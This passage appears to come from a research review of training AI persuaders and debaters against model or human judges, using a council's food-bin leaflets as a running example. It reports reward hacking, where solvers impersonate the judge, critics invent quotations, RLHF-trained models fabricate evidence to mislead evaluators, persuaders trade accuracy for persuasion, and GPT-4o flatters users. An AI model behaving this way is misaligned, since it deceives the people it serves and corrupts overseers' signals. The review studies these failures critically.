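| Questions used | 7B: persuasion | 7B: truth | 32B: persuasion | 32B: truth | 72B: persuasion | 72B: truth |
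|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −2.3 | 11.7 | 1.5 | 3.3 | −7.1 | 2.6 |
| 5 | −2.8 | 4.7 | −1.9 | 0.0 | −2.3 | −6.0 |
| 10 | −1.1 | 4.8 | 0.0 | 2.5 | −0.7 | 2.3 |
| 100 | −0.4 | 0.2 | −0.3 | −1.9 | −0.4 | 2.8 |

Persuasion had the lower figure in 10 of the 12 comparisons, by up to 13.9 points. Reedi and colleagues conclude that competing to persuade teaches reasoning that transfers better to new questions.

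The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than the count suggests. The persuasion tournament never used the right answers, so its prompts had little opportunity to adapt to them, and one would expect a gap near zero even if the prompts had learned nothing useful. The largest difference comes from a tournament with three questions, where a single question changes accuracy by 33 points. With 100 questions, the persuasion prompts had a clearly smaller gap only in the largest model. Accuracy on new questions is a better test, and Reedi and colleagues report that persuasion often matched or beat truth on it. Even a tie would be useful, since the persuasion version needs no answer key.

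In one experiment, judges were more accurate when the debaters' prompts had higher persuasion ratings, with a correlation of 0.89. But some of the prompts were deliberately bad, such as one telling the debater to use incoherent arguments. Debaters given these prompts will lose debates and confuse the judge, which raises the correlation without showing that the most persuasive debaters are the most truthful.

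One reason to doubt this is the run mentioned earlier, in which deceptive prompts overtook logical ones in the last two generations. After 20 generations, the deceptive prompts shown in the paper had grown from phrases like "You lie" into long instructions to pose as a leading expert and claim that other experts agreed. The printed instructions for the debaters and judge don't mention verified quotations, so the judge may have had no way to catch an invented fact. Reedi and colleagues advise against optimising for persuasion alone.

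### A critic to restrain the persuader

Google DeepMind's *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (August 2026) is the closest of these experiments to the training loops described elsewhere in this report, because it used extended reinforcement learning against a frozen judge. The solver, a model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash family, wrote a solution and an answer to each competition mathematics problem, and the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judged whether the answer was right. On its own, the judge solved only 67 per cent of the test problems.

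The researchers compared three kinds of training:

1. Without a critic, the judge read the solution and voted eight times. If six votes went to the solver, its reward was 0.75.
2. With a critic, the same model also played an opponent that wrote a short criticism before the judge voted. The critic's reward was 1 minus the solver's, so in this example 0.25.
3. With true labels, a program compared the solver's answer with the correct one.

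Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. The judge's verdicts also agreed less and less with the truth. By 30 per cent of the way through training, about nine in ten solutions contained remarks impersonating the judge or the absent critic, and by 60 per cent almost all did. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

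With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer and accuracy held near its peak. The peak was also higher, at 74.7 per cent compared with 72.6 per cent without a critic. Training on true labels reached 77.3 per cent, so the critic closed 45 per cent of the accuracy gap between training on the judge's rewards and training on true labels.

The researchers consider the lasting accuracy more important than the two extra points. A developer without an answer key can't see when accuracy peaks, so they don't know when to stop. The council would have the same problem between surveys of residents.

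Part of this stability may be due to slower learning. The runs with a critic used a quarter of the learning rate, and only half of each batch trained the solver, so the solver had less opportunity to find the judge's weaknesses in the same number of steps. But slower learning doesn't easily explain the higher peak. The researchers estimate a 99.9 per cent probability that the peak was higher with a critic, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

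Two simpler remedies failed. Asking the judge to choose the better of two solutions led to faster reward hacking than asking it about one, because the judge preferred solutions for reasons other than correctness. Persuasion research often relies on such comparisons, so it may have the same problem. Making the solver write in short numbered steps caused its accuracy to peak lower and then fall faster.

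When the researchers used a fifth of the problems for training, the solver trained on true labels did much worse on new problems than on the ones it had trained on, but a solver trained on the judge's votes earned nearly as much reward on both. They attribute this to mathematical skills being specific to particular problems, while a judge's weaknesses are much the same everywhere. If this holds for persuasion, testing a persuader on held-out topics won't reveal reward hacking, because a trick that raises the score of a leaflet about food bins would also raise the score of one about parking.

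### When the critic exploits the judge

A critic can exploit the judge as well. In DeepMind's early experiments, the critic wrote longer and longer criticisms and soon won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. The researchers fixed this by penalising criticisms over a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, though a critic may need more than 150 words to explain a subtle error. They think models trained by debate will probably exploit the judge unless some rule restrains them.

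The critic's instructions made no lasting difference. One version told it to act as an honest broker and confirm correct solutions, which it often did early in training. Later it rarely conceded and behaved just like a critic told to attack, because its reward depended on the solver losing. It pointed out missing steps, but it also complained about trivial ambiguities in the question.

Reward could also override an instruction in a beneficial way. When the researchers told the solver to give wrong answers, it did so at first, but training soon taught it to solve the problems, because correct solutions were easier to defend. This was a mild test, since the solver was only following an instruction and had no learned habit of deceiving.

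With a weaker judge, which could not reason before voting and had to answer in under 50 words, the critic invented quotations and falsely accused the solver of misreading the question. Letting the solver reply raised this judge's accuracy close to what the stronger judge achieved without a reply, even though the solver's replies relied on capital letters and accusations. With the stronger judge, a reply did not help. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), which let the critic agree with the solution, also found that replies did not help.

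Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with a Qwen model and easier mathematics problems. According to the DeepMind researchers, the solver became more accurate while the critic learned to fool the judge with spurious objections. They note that the Qwen model could already solve most of the problems, and they think Wells and colleagues limited the length of its reasoning for that reason.

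Accuracy can rise even when the critic misleads the judge, because spurious objections that lower every solution's score equally don't change the ranking. They reduce accuracy when they lower the scores of good solutions more than those of bad ones.

In 2026, Gould and colleagues at Arcadia Alignment, a research group, studied how much it matters that the critic learns. They did this by selecting drafts, without changing any weights. For each problem, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 criticisms of each solution and 20 replies to each criticism, and a weaker model scored the results. The researchers could then calculate what would happen if each side picked the best of any smaller number of drafts.

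Suppose the judge gives solution A 0.8 and solution B 0.6 when it sees them without criticism. A contains a mistake, and the strongest criticism reduces its score to 0.3, while the strongest criticism of B reduces its score only to 0.5. The higher-scoring solution is therefore A without a critic and B with one.

On programming problems and formal proofs, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone raised the score but lowered accuracy. Adding a critic largely corrected this. On visual puzzles, selection improved accuracy by about 20 points even without a critic. Picking the most damaging criticism instead of a random one made no measurable difference to accuracy on any of the three tasks.

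This seems to conflict with DeepMind's early tests, in which a critic that didn't learn was no better than no critic. The amount of optimisation may explain the difference, since a solver trained for thousands of steps can learn what a fixed critic tends to miss, while one that only picks from 20 drafts can't. The Arcadia study was also too small to rule out a modest benefit. Its main results cover 28 problems, and generating the drafts cost about 500 dollars per problem.

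### People and models as judges

Most of these experiments used model judges. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) compared model judges with people. The debates concerned little-known facts about science and technology, such as whether supersonic airliners had ever been in service. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, with no training for the task and no verified quotations. Across several experiments, the researchers recruited 507 people, about half of whom began with a false general belief about their topic.

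Each person chose between two statements before and after reading a debate. The share who chose correctly rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. When people had a conversation with a lone persuader instead, the share went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, a change that could easily be due to chance.

The improvement is statistically significant but hard to interpret, because the readers of the debate started below 50 per cent. If the debate had only confused them into guessing, their accuracy would still have risen by almost 9 points. The percentages correspond to 53 right answers from 92 people after the debate, and pure guessing would produce at least that many about 9 per cent of the time. The group with a lone persuader started near 50 per cent, so it could not have improved in the same way by guessing.

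When the researchers grouped people and weighted each person's vote by their confidence, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. Discussing the debate in a group did not improve accuracy.

The paper's title is too sweeping about models, because only some model judges benefited from reading debates. When the researchers gave the models no prior beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent after reading debates. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, though this could be due to chance, and the small Gemma 3 model fell from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent. When the researchers instructed models to start from a true or false general belief, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 50.3 to 60.1 per cent and GPT-4o from 53.8 to 60.9 per cent. A developer therefore can't assume that a given model judge will benefit.

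People did far better in the experiment by Khan and colleagues, where they reached 88 per cent accuracy. Those judges had training and verified quotations, and their questions had answers in a short text, whereas the participants in the 2026 study could rely only on what the debaters said. Good evidence may therefore matter more than whether the judge is a person or a model.

### Questions with no known answer

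The council's campaign involves both facts and values. Someone could test whether a sealed bin smells after a week, but whether the council should require every household to use one depends partly on how people weigh convenience against waste. Debate helps a judge when the right side has evidence that the wrong side lacks, and on a question of values there may be no such side.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, held debates on moral dilemmas and matters of opinion. They first asked four models each question several times in different words and kept 145 questions on which every model answered consistently. They then described to each model a judge likely to disagree with its answer, and let the model choose a side. The models tended to choose the side the judge was likely to favor, but they won more often when they argued for their original answer.

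That result resembles the advantage of truth in other debates, but there was no answer key to show whether the winning answers were correct. The judge was another language model, and models trained on similar text may share opinions. A debater that argues for its usual answer may often be arguing for the judge's usual answer too. The arguments a model made against its usual answer also received higher ratings for quality, even though they won less often.

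Even on factual questions, truth may give a persuader little advantage with people who are unsure. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people talked with a model that argued for either a true or a false answer. When they had little confidence in their own view, the model was equally persuasive whether its answer was true or false. False answers were less persuasive only with people who were already confident of the truth. Arguing for the truth also helped models less than it helped human persuaders. These conversations had no opposing debater, so the findings are consistent with the poor results for lone persuaders in the experiments above. The council's situation is similar, because most residents have never owned a food bin and will read one leaflet without a reply.

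Debate could still help the council predict which of two leaflets will change more minds, though none of these studies tried this. The council can find the answer with a survey, even if the policy itself is a matter of opinion. A critic could argue to the judge that a leaflet's statistics will bore people or that its tone will annoy them, and the council could check the judge's verdicts against residents' reactions.

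It would probably be harder than the mathematics task. A judge can't check a claim about how residents will react the way it can check a line of algebra, and the model judges tested on ChangeMyView could barely predict such reactions. Even a critic that knows the truth may struggle to convince the judge. A critic that DeepMind trained with true labels learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but it learned only slowly to persuade the judge.

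## Randomised trials on people

Researchers can check the outcome of a debate about a story by reading the story, but there is no correct opinion of food bins to check a resident's opinion against. The council would therefore need a randomised trial to find out whether training worked. Few researchers have run such a trial on a system trained to persuade. El and Zou's test with people measured only which of two sales pitches the participants preferred.

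### Choosing each reply with a reward model

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports the largest trials. In its three experiments, 42,357 people took part a total of 76,977 times. British adults rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, chatted with one of 19 models that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. The chats took nine minutes on average. Most people in the control group chatted with a model about a neutral topic such as cats or smartphones.

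The researchers trained the reward model on 56,283 conversations from the first experiment. They cut each conversation short after every turn and trained the model to predict, from each partial conversation, how persuasive the whole one would be. To prevent overfitting, they also trained it to predict the person's next message and their ratings of the conversation. In the later experiments, the reward model chose each reply from 12 or 20 drafts. Because it predicted the person's opinion at the end of the conversation, it could favour a question that would not help until two turns later.

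The second experiment compared this method with imitation, which meant fine-tuning a model on 9,270 of the most successful conversations from the first experiment. The researchers tested two Llama models, with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters, each with imitation alone, with the reward model alone, with both and with neither.

| Persuaders | Method | Effect without it | Change in effect |
|---|---|---|---|
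| Two open Llama models | Reward model, 12 drafts | 7.3 points | +2.32 |
| Two open Llama models | Imitation | 7.3 points | +0.26 (could be chance) |
| Commercial models, both experiments | Reward model, 12 or 20 drafts | 9.8 points | +0.63 |

The reward model increased the open models' persuasive effect by almost a third. Imitation added little or nothing, and combining the two methods brought no detectable extra benefit.

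The way Hackenburg and colleagues chose conversations to imitate may explain the poor result. They predicted each participant's final opinion from the starting opinion, the issue and personal details, and kept the quarter of conversations in which the final opinion most exceeded the prediction. Many of these probably involved unusually persuadable people, or people who happened to answer differently the second time. The reward model learned from the same noisy answers, but it also learned from conversations that failed to persuade, and it could average out the noise over many more conversations.

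The reward model raised the smaller Llama model's effect from about 6 points to 9, according to the preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues. The smaller model was then at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which moved people 8.5 points in the same experiment. The researchers conclude that people with limited computing power could build highly persuasive systems. However, the reward model was a version of GPT-4o and scored 12 drafts for every message, so the full system was not small and still depended on a commercial model.

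The commercial models gained less. In the second experiment, with 12 drafts, the change was −0.08 points, and in the third, with 20 drafts, it was +0.80. The second experiment had fewer participants for this comparison, and its result is compatible with a true gain of about 0.8. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that commercial models write more consistent replies, so the judge has less variation to select from. The selection formula also gives a smaller gain when the drafts differ little in persuasiveness.

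The trials tested one round of selection rather than a repeated training loop. The researchers trained the reward model once, used it to choose replies, and did not retrain it on the reactions to those replies. They also never used its scores to update any persuader's weights. In an average conversation of seven turns, the open models wrote about 84 drafts and sent seven, which is mild optimisation compared with a long run of reinforcement learning.

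Hackenburg and colleagues think 2.32 points is probably a lower bound for this kind of reward model. All the drafts for a given reply followed the same instruction, such as to tell stories or cite evidence. Drafts written under different instructions would have given the judge more variety to choose from. Repeated training might increase the effect further, or it might teach the persuader to exploit the judge's errors. The trials also reused most of the issues the reward model was trained on, so they don't show how well it would work on a new topic such as food bins.

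### More claims, and fewer of them accurate

Selection by the reward model also made the open models' conversations more informative, adding an average of 1.15 checkable claims. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that such claims explain much of conversational AI's persuasiveness. They had randomly assigned models to eight persuasion strategies, and the instruction to provide facts and evidence worked best, moving people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Across the eight strategies, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 points more persuasion.

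At that rate, 1.15 extra claims would account for only about 0.35 of the reward model's 2.32 points, or 15 per cent. For the commercial models in the third experiment, 0.32 extra claims would account for about 0.10 of 0.80 points. The first few claims in a conversation may persuade people more than later ones, which would make the share larger. Even so, the reward model probably selected replies for more than the number of facts in them. It may have favoured replies whose facts mattered to the person, or replies that answered their objections.

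With the reward model, the open models were more persuasive but less accurate, and their share of accurate claims fell by 2.22 percentage points. GPT-4o extracted 466,769 claims from the conversations, and a version of it with web search scored each from 0 to 100. Claims that scored above 50 counted as accurate, and 81 per cent of all claims did so. On a sample of 198 messages, the model's scores had a correlation of 0.84 with the average scores of two professional fact-checkers.

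Other ways of increasing persuasion came with larger losses of accuracy. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower. When the researchers told the newer version to provide facts and evidence, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions.

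Training by imitation raised the open Llama models' accuracy by 4.89 points but didn't make them detectably more persuasive. The examples came only from the more persuasive models in the first experiment, which were also more accurate, and the Llama models may have picked up that accuracy. Training on persuasive conversations therefore doesn't have to make a model less accurate, although the method that increased persuasion did reduce accuracy.

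The researchers also combined the most persuasive models, instructions and training methods. In the 500 conversations they expected to work best, the average effect was 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 across all conversations. The models made an average of 22.5 claims in these conversations, and 30 per cent of the claims were inaccurate, or nearly seven per conversation, compared with about one in an average conversation.

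### Whether false claims persuade

A persuader could make more false claims because false claims persuade better, or because it runs short of true ones. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which helped run the trials, has not settled on either explanation, but its *How do AI models persuade?* suggests that a model asked for more and more information may use up the facts it knows reliably and turn to weaker material.

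Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether fabrication itself makes a model more persuasive by telling the larger Llama model to use fabricated information. Its conversations were 0.73 points less persuasive than those of the same model with the ordinary instruction to give information. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 1.74 points less persuasive to 0.28 points more, so the difference could be due to chance, but the instruction to fabricate is unlikely to have helped much.

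But the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.51 percentage points, or about one claim in forty. The experiment is therefore good evidence about the effect of this instruction, but only weakly shows how persuasive false claims are. A model that followed the instruction more fully, or made more convincing false claims, might have had a different effect.

The researchers also compared all the conditions in their trials statistically. In the third experiment, each extra accurate claim was associated with 0.31 points more persuasion, while each extra inaccurate claim was associated with almost none. This comparison may be misleading because the conditions also used different models, and a model that gets facts wrong may argue badly in other ways.

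Later trials found evidence to the contrary. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. Participants' ratings of whether their partner had lied or made things up were almost unrelated to the share of inaccurate claims (a correlation of 0.05). Participants also felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones.

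False claims may therefore persuade people as well as true ones in a short chat, or a little less well. In either case, little would stop the persuader from learning to make false claims during training. If people can't spot false claims, a judge trained on their opinions won't learn to score such claims lower, and the persuader can use whatever claims are easiest to produce, true or not. The council would need a separate check on accuracy, such as a fact-checker that removes leaflets with false claims before the judge scores them.

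### Fine-tuning on arguments and on pairs of arguments

*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (October 2026) changed the persuader's weights instead of selecting its replies. In the trial, 835 Americans each read texts on ten divisive political questions, such as whether to ban fossil fuels, and gave their opinion before and after each text. The texts came from GPT-4 or from one of three versions of a small Llama model, and a control group read neutral texts. The Llama model's refusals had been removed before the persuasion training.

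| Text | People | Average change in opinion | Change beyond the control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral text | 156 | 0.056 | – |
| GPT-4 | 164 | 0.055 | −0.002 |
| Llama trained on conspiracy texts | 164 | 0.103 | 0.046 |
| The same, then trained on persuasive arguments | 175 | 0.178 | 0.122 |
| The same, then preference optimisation | 176 | 0.185 | 0.129 |

Supervised training on persuasive arguments raised the average change by 0.30 standard deviations. The 73 per cent increase mentioned earlier includes the change that also occurred in the control group. With that change subtracted, the model's effect was about 2.6 times as large after training as before.

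The models' different starting points may explain why this result appears to contradict the trials by Hackenburg and colleagues, where imitation had no detectable effect. Those trials began with models that could already hold a sensible conversation and argue a case. The 2026 trial began with a model that had just been trained on conspiracy websites, and part of that model's improvement may have come from learning to write an ordinary argument again.

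Preference optimisation added 0.03 standard deviations to the model's effect. With about 175 people in each group, the confidence interval runs from roughly −0.18 to +0.24, so the researchers could not distinguish the gain from zero. Preference optimisation could have made the model's effect anywhere from around 40 per cent weaker to 50 per cent stronger.

The trial could reliably detect only a large benefit from preference optimisation. It had about an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gain of 0.30 standard deviations, as much as the previous stage had added, but only about a 15 per cent chance of detecting a gain of 0.10. Raising that chance to 80 per cent would take nearly 1,600 people in each group. The researchers had planned for an effect of 0.33, a figure from a study of personalised messages. They warn that finding no significant difference doesn't establish that the two models are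 equally persuasive.

The training data also gave preference optimisation little chance to help. The model was trained for a single round on fixed pairs from the same few thousand records as the previous stage. Different people had read the two arguments in a pair, so many pairs may reflect a difference between readers rather than between arguments. Repeatedly collecting reactions to the latest drafts and training on them might work better.

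Other results from the trial are puzzling. GPT-4 was no more persuasive than a neutral text, even when it was told to persuade and given details about each reader, whereas a single 200-word message from GPT-4o moved opinion by about 6 points out of 100 in the British trials. A follow-up analysis also estimated that preference optimisation made the model less persuasive whether readers began with low, middling or high agreement, which is hard to reconcile with the almost equal group averages. The researchers did not preregister their plan, though they state that they fixed it before collecting data.

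### Feedback training that made wrong answers convincing

Unlike these two trials, an earlier experiment repeatedly updated a model against a judge and then measured the effect on people, although nobody had set out to train a persuader. Chatbot developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which they train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer and then train the chatbot on its scores. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this makes answers more correct or only more convincing.

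The researchers used programming problems and questions about long stories and articles. Each question had one right and one wrong answer. A small Llama model chose an answer and argued for it, while another small model wrote the programs. The researchers trained both models with PPO. For the reading questions, they tried two reward models. One had learned from judgments that Khan and colleagues collected in their debate study, and the other from general preferences between chatbot answers. A program earned the reward if it passed two simple tests, similar to those people write when they check code.

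The researchers then recruited 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience, and paid them more for correct judgments. The readers had three minutes per question and the students ten minutes per program. The table shows how their judgments of 250 problems per task changed after the models' training.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' errors | Wrong answers approved |
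|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' accuracy hardly improved. When the researchers rewarded correctness instead, accuracy improved and the models misled people much less often. This suggests that errors in the reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused the problem.

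On the reading questions, the trained model invented more believable evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Before training, it sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so evaluators had to rely on their own tests. Many wrong programs passed all of these tests, although the model had never trained on them.

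Evaluators who had taken no part in training approved the trained models' answers more often, so the models' success with the judge carried over to people. Reinforcement learning against an imperfect reward can therefore teach a model to convince people by methods the reward does not specify, such as inventing statistics.

Greater persuasiveness doesn't explain every result. If accuracy stayed the same, the figures for the reading task with the first reward model imply that evaluators rejected more right answers and approved more wrong ones. The training seems to have made right and wrong answers harder to tell apart. The time limit also helped the model, since few people can check an argument against a 5,000-token text in three minutes. A resident glancing at a leaflet would check it even less carefully.

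Google DeepMind's later experiment with a mathematics solver, described above, found a similar problem with a model judge. The finding that people can't tell which conversation partners make false claims extends the concern from test answers to political opinions. Nobody had trained the AI systems in those conversations to deceive, or even specifically to persuade.

### AI against expert persuaders

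The conversations came from four experiments that Hackenburg and colleagues reported in June 2026. The experiments compared AI systems with several kinds of human persuader in 18,978 text conversations. The people being persuaded did not know whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The table gives the human persuaders' effects on political opinions and how much larger the AI systems' effects were.

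| Human persuaders | Effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people recruited online | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| The best performers from a tournament of 1,154 people | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

The 56 debaters, four of them world champions, chose the issues, spent an average of eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Then 43 of them received coaching, in which they could practise against the AI, see how much each of their earlier conversations had changed the other person's opinion, and read what the AI would have said in their place. After the coaching they made more factual claims, but their effect on opinions rose by only 1.0 point, which could be due to chance.

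The result was similar for charity donations. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children competed against Claude Opus 4.6, and participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral conversation, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and Claude by 21.3 pence.

The AI systems were commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, with no special training in persuasion. The researchers gave them written instructions and did not use the reward model. For the political conversations, they told the systems to provide facts and evidence, the instruction that had worked best of the eight in the 2025 trials. The systems therefore benefited from one round of selection on human data, but only of an instruction, not of replies. Their developers' general training may also have unintentionally made them more persuasive.

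The results show how persuasive a strong model is before persuasion training, but not how much that training would add. In the opinion experiments, the AI systems moved people by around 13 to 14 points. The reward model's average gain of 0.63 points with earlier commercial models looks small by comparison.

The researchers also limited some AI systems to the debaters' speed and message length. These systems took 92 seconds to reply and wrote about 55 words per message, compared with less than a second and an average of 294 words without the limits. Their effect fell by 4.2 points, and the estimated difference between them and the coached debaters was zero, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points.

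The tie implies that the AI's advantage came mainly from the length and speed of its writing. Under the same limits, it argued about as well as a coached expert. The experiment limited length and speed together, so it can't show which mattered more. The comparison also slightly favoured the AI, whose conversations lasted 6.4 turns on average, compared with 4.7 for the debaters.

Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the AI's advantage to the number of factual claims it made, which fell from about 37 per conversation to 12 under the limits. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the logarithm of the number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasion. Yet the coached debaters matched the limited AI with far fewer claims. Coaching added about 1.6 claims per conversation, an increase of 54 per cent, which implies a total of between four and five. The debaters must have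 got more from each claim, or persuaded people in other ways.

The council's fixed-length leaflet removes much of the advantage AI had in these trials. A persuader can't win residents over with thirty more facts if the leaflet only has room for five. Training might still help the persuader choose the best five, but this would require a judge that can recognise good claims and doesn't simply count them. None of these trials tested a reward model under a length limit.

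### How long the effects last

The effects of ordinary AI conversations fade, but not completely. In the 2025 trials by Hackenburg and colleagues, GPT-4o's effect fell from about 9 points to between 3.2 and 3.8 points after a month, or 36 to 42 per cent of its initial size.

People who read a single 200-word message kept a larger share of their initial change. The message's effect fell from 6.1 points to 3.0, and after a month the conversation's clear lead had almost disappeared. The estimates are uncertain, so a difference of a point or two could remain. Still, a council that cares about residents' opinions next month might do nearly as well with a leaflet as with a chatbot.

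The 2026 trials followed people for longer. Five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. When participants in the charity experiment received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave. The researchers did not plan these follow-ups in advance, and only some participants returned.

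Nobody recontacted the people who received replies chosen by the reward model. If the extra 2.32 points from using it faded at the same rate as the effect of ordinary conversations, between 0.8 and 1.0 points would remain after a month. The gain might fade faster, because the reward model learned only from opinions that people gave straight after a conversation.

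## Deployed systems trained on audience response

Companies that reach people online can train a persuader on what those people do, without asking for their opinions. Meta has trained a model to write advertisements using Facebook's records of whether people click on each advertisement they see. It then tested the model in a randomised trial on its own platform.

### How Meta trained on clicks

Meta's Text Generation tool suggests new wordings for an advertisement. The advertiser can use, edit or ignore the suggestions, and can run up to five versions at once. Meta launched the tool in November 2023 with a small Llama model trained to imitate rewritten advertisements. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes AdLlama, a successor trained on clicks.

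The data for the reward model came from an older tool that advertisers used to test several texts written by people. The researchers paired versions that had the same picture, title and target audience and differed only in the main text. The winner was the version with the higher click-through rate, the share of views that lead to a click. Each version had at least 2,000 views, and there were about 7 million pairs.

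The reward model picked the winner in about 57 per cent of held-out pairs. In the Gaussian model, that corresponds to a correlation of only 0.22. But the labels were noisy, so the reward model was probably more accurate than this suggests. If people click on one text 3.0 per cent of the time and on another 3.3 per cent of the time, then after 2,000 views each, the better text will have the higher recorded rate only about 71 per cent of the time. The older tool also favoured versions that were doing well, so two versions may have reached somewhat different people, and more views would not remove that error.

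The researchers then trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama model with PPO to maximise

judge's score − β × KL divergence − α × length

The researchers added the length penalty because the model tended to write overly long advertisements. The judge's score still kept rising after the text had started to become irrelevant or repetitive, which they attribute to over-optimisation. They chose a version from before the decline using a second reward model, trained on different data, and a small number of human comparisons.

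### The live test

For ten weeks in early 2024, Meta randomly gave 34,849 American advertisers either AdLlama or an improved imitation model. The advertisers created about 640,000 versions of their advertisements. The click-through rate was roughly 3.3 per cent with AdLlama and 3.1 per cent with the imitation model, a difference of about two clicks per thousand views.

That is a relative increase of 6.7 per cent (p = 0.03). The standard error implies a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.7 to 13.2 per cent, so the true gain could be very small or twice the estimate. These figures are adjusted for each advertiser's past click rate and other characteristics. Before adjustment, the rates were 3.04 and 3.44 per cent, a relative difference of 13 per cent. The adjustment probably makes such a difference because advertisers differ enormously in size, and a few large ones can strongly affect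 the totals.

Both groups had an AI tool, so the trial measured what reinforcement learning added to imitation, not how AI-written advertisements compare with human ones. Some of the gain may have come from Facebook's delivery system having more versions of each advertisement to choose from, rather than from better wording. Advertisers with AdLlama created 18.5 per cent more versions (19.9 on average, compared with 16.8) but did not create more advertisements.

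Other features of the trial could have made the estimate too low or too high. Advertisers were free to ignore the suggestions, so the gain from using them may have been larger than the average. But advertisers compete for the same people's attention, so some of the extra clicks may have come at the expense of the other group. In that case, the gain would shrink if every advertiser had AdLlama.

The increase was much smaller than in the simulated telesales study, but Meta's audience was people using Facebook for their own reasons. The increase also came from one round of training on human-written advertisements. Meta did not train AdLlama on clicks on the text it generated, but Jiang and colleagues suggest doing so as a next step. This would supply the new human reactions that a frozen judge lacks.

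Jiang and colleagues also cite *Causal Alignment* (2024), a smaller study of language models in email marketing.

### What a click shows and what a survey shows

Suppose the council runs an online advertisement with a link for ordering a free food bin. Clicking the link is a small, everyday action, and people who do it usually don't think of themselves as participants in a study. Survey participants know they are in a study and may give the answer they think the researchers want. They also read text they might have skipped at home, so a survey can make a leaflet look effective even if nobody would normally read it.

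A click shows much less about what a person believes than a survey answer does. An advertisement that read "Your bin collection is about to change" might attract many worried residents without changing anyone's view of food waste. Click rates also leave out the effect on people who don't click, who account for 967 of every 1,000 views at a click rate of 3.3 per cent. If the advertisement annoyed a hundred of those viewers, the click rate would not show it, but a survey with a control group could, because the average opinion would fall.

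Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that an advertiser's real goal is usually a purchase rather than a click, but purchases are too rare to give a clear signal. If one click in 50 led to a purchase, measuring purchases as precisely as clicks would take about 50 times as many views. The paper doesn't report whether AdLlama increased sales.

The paper also doesn't report how accurate the advertisements were, although the researchers knew that the model might make up details. Some of the imitation model's training examples were written by a larger Llama model, and these contained more false details than the examples written by people. A reward for clicks would not discourage such details, and misrepresentation rose in El and Zou's simulated sales study.

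### When ChatGPT learned to please

Companies can also train models on users' approval. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

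The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI combines many rewards, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. It believes the update's changes together weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI did not publish the reward weights, but an invented example shows how this could happen. A resident tells a council's chatbot that food bins never need rinsing. An honest reply scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.5 on predicted user ratings, while a reply that agrees with the resident scores 0.6 and 0.9. If user ratings count for 25 per cent of the total, the honest reply scores higher overall, at 0.725 against 0.675. If they count for 40 per cent, the reply that agrees scores higher, at 0.72 against 0.68.

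The checks before release did not stop the update. OpenAI's automatic tests generally looked good, and users in a small randomised trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' reactions. The trial had the same weakness as the new reward, because both measured whether users liked the replies. Testing on people corrects a judge's errors only if the test measures something closer to the real goal than the judge does.

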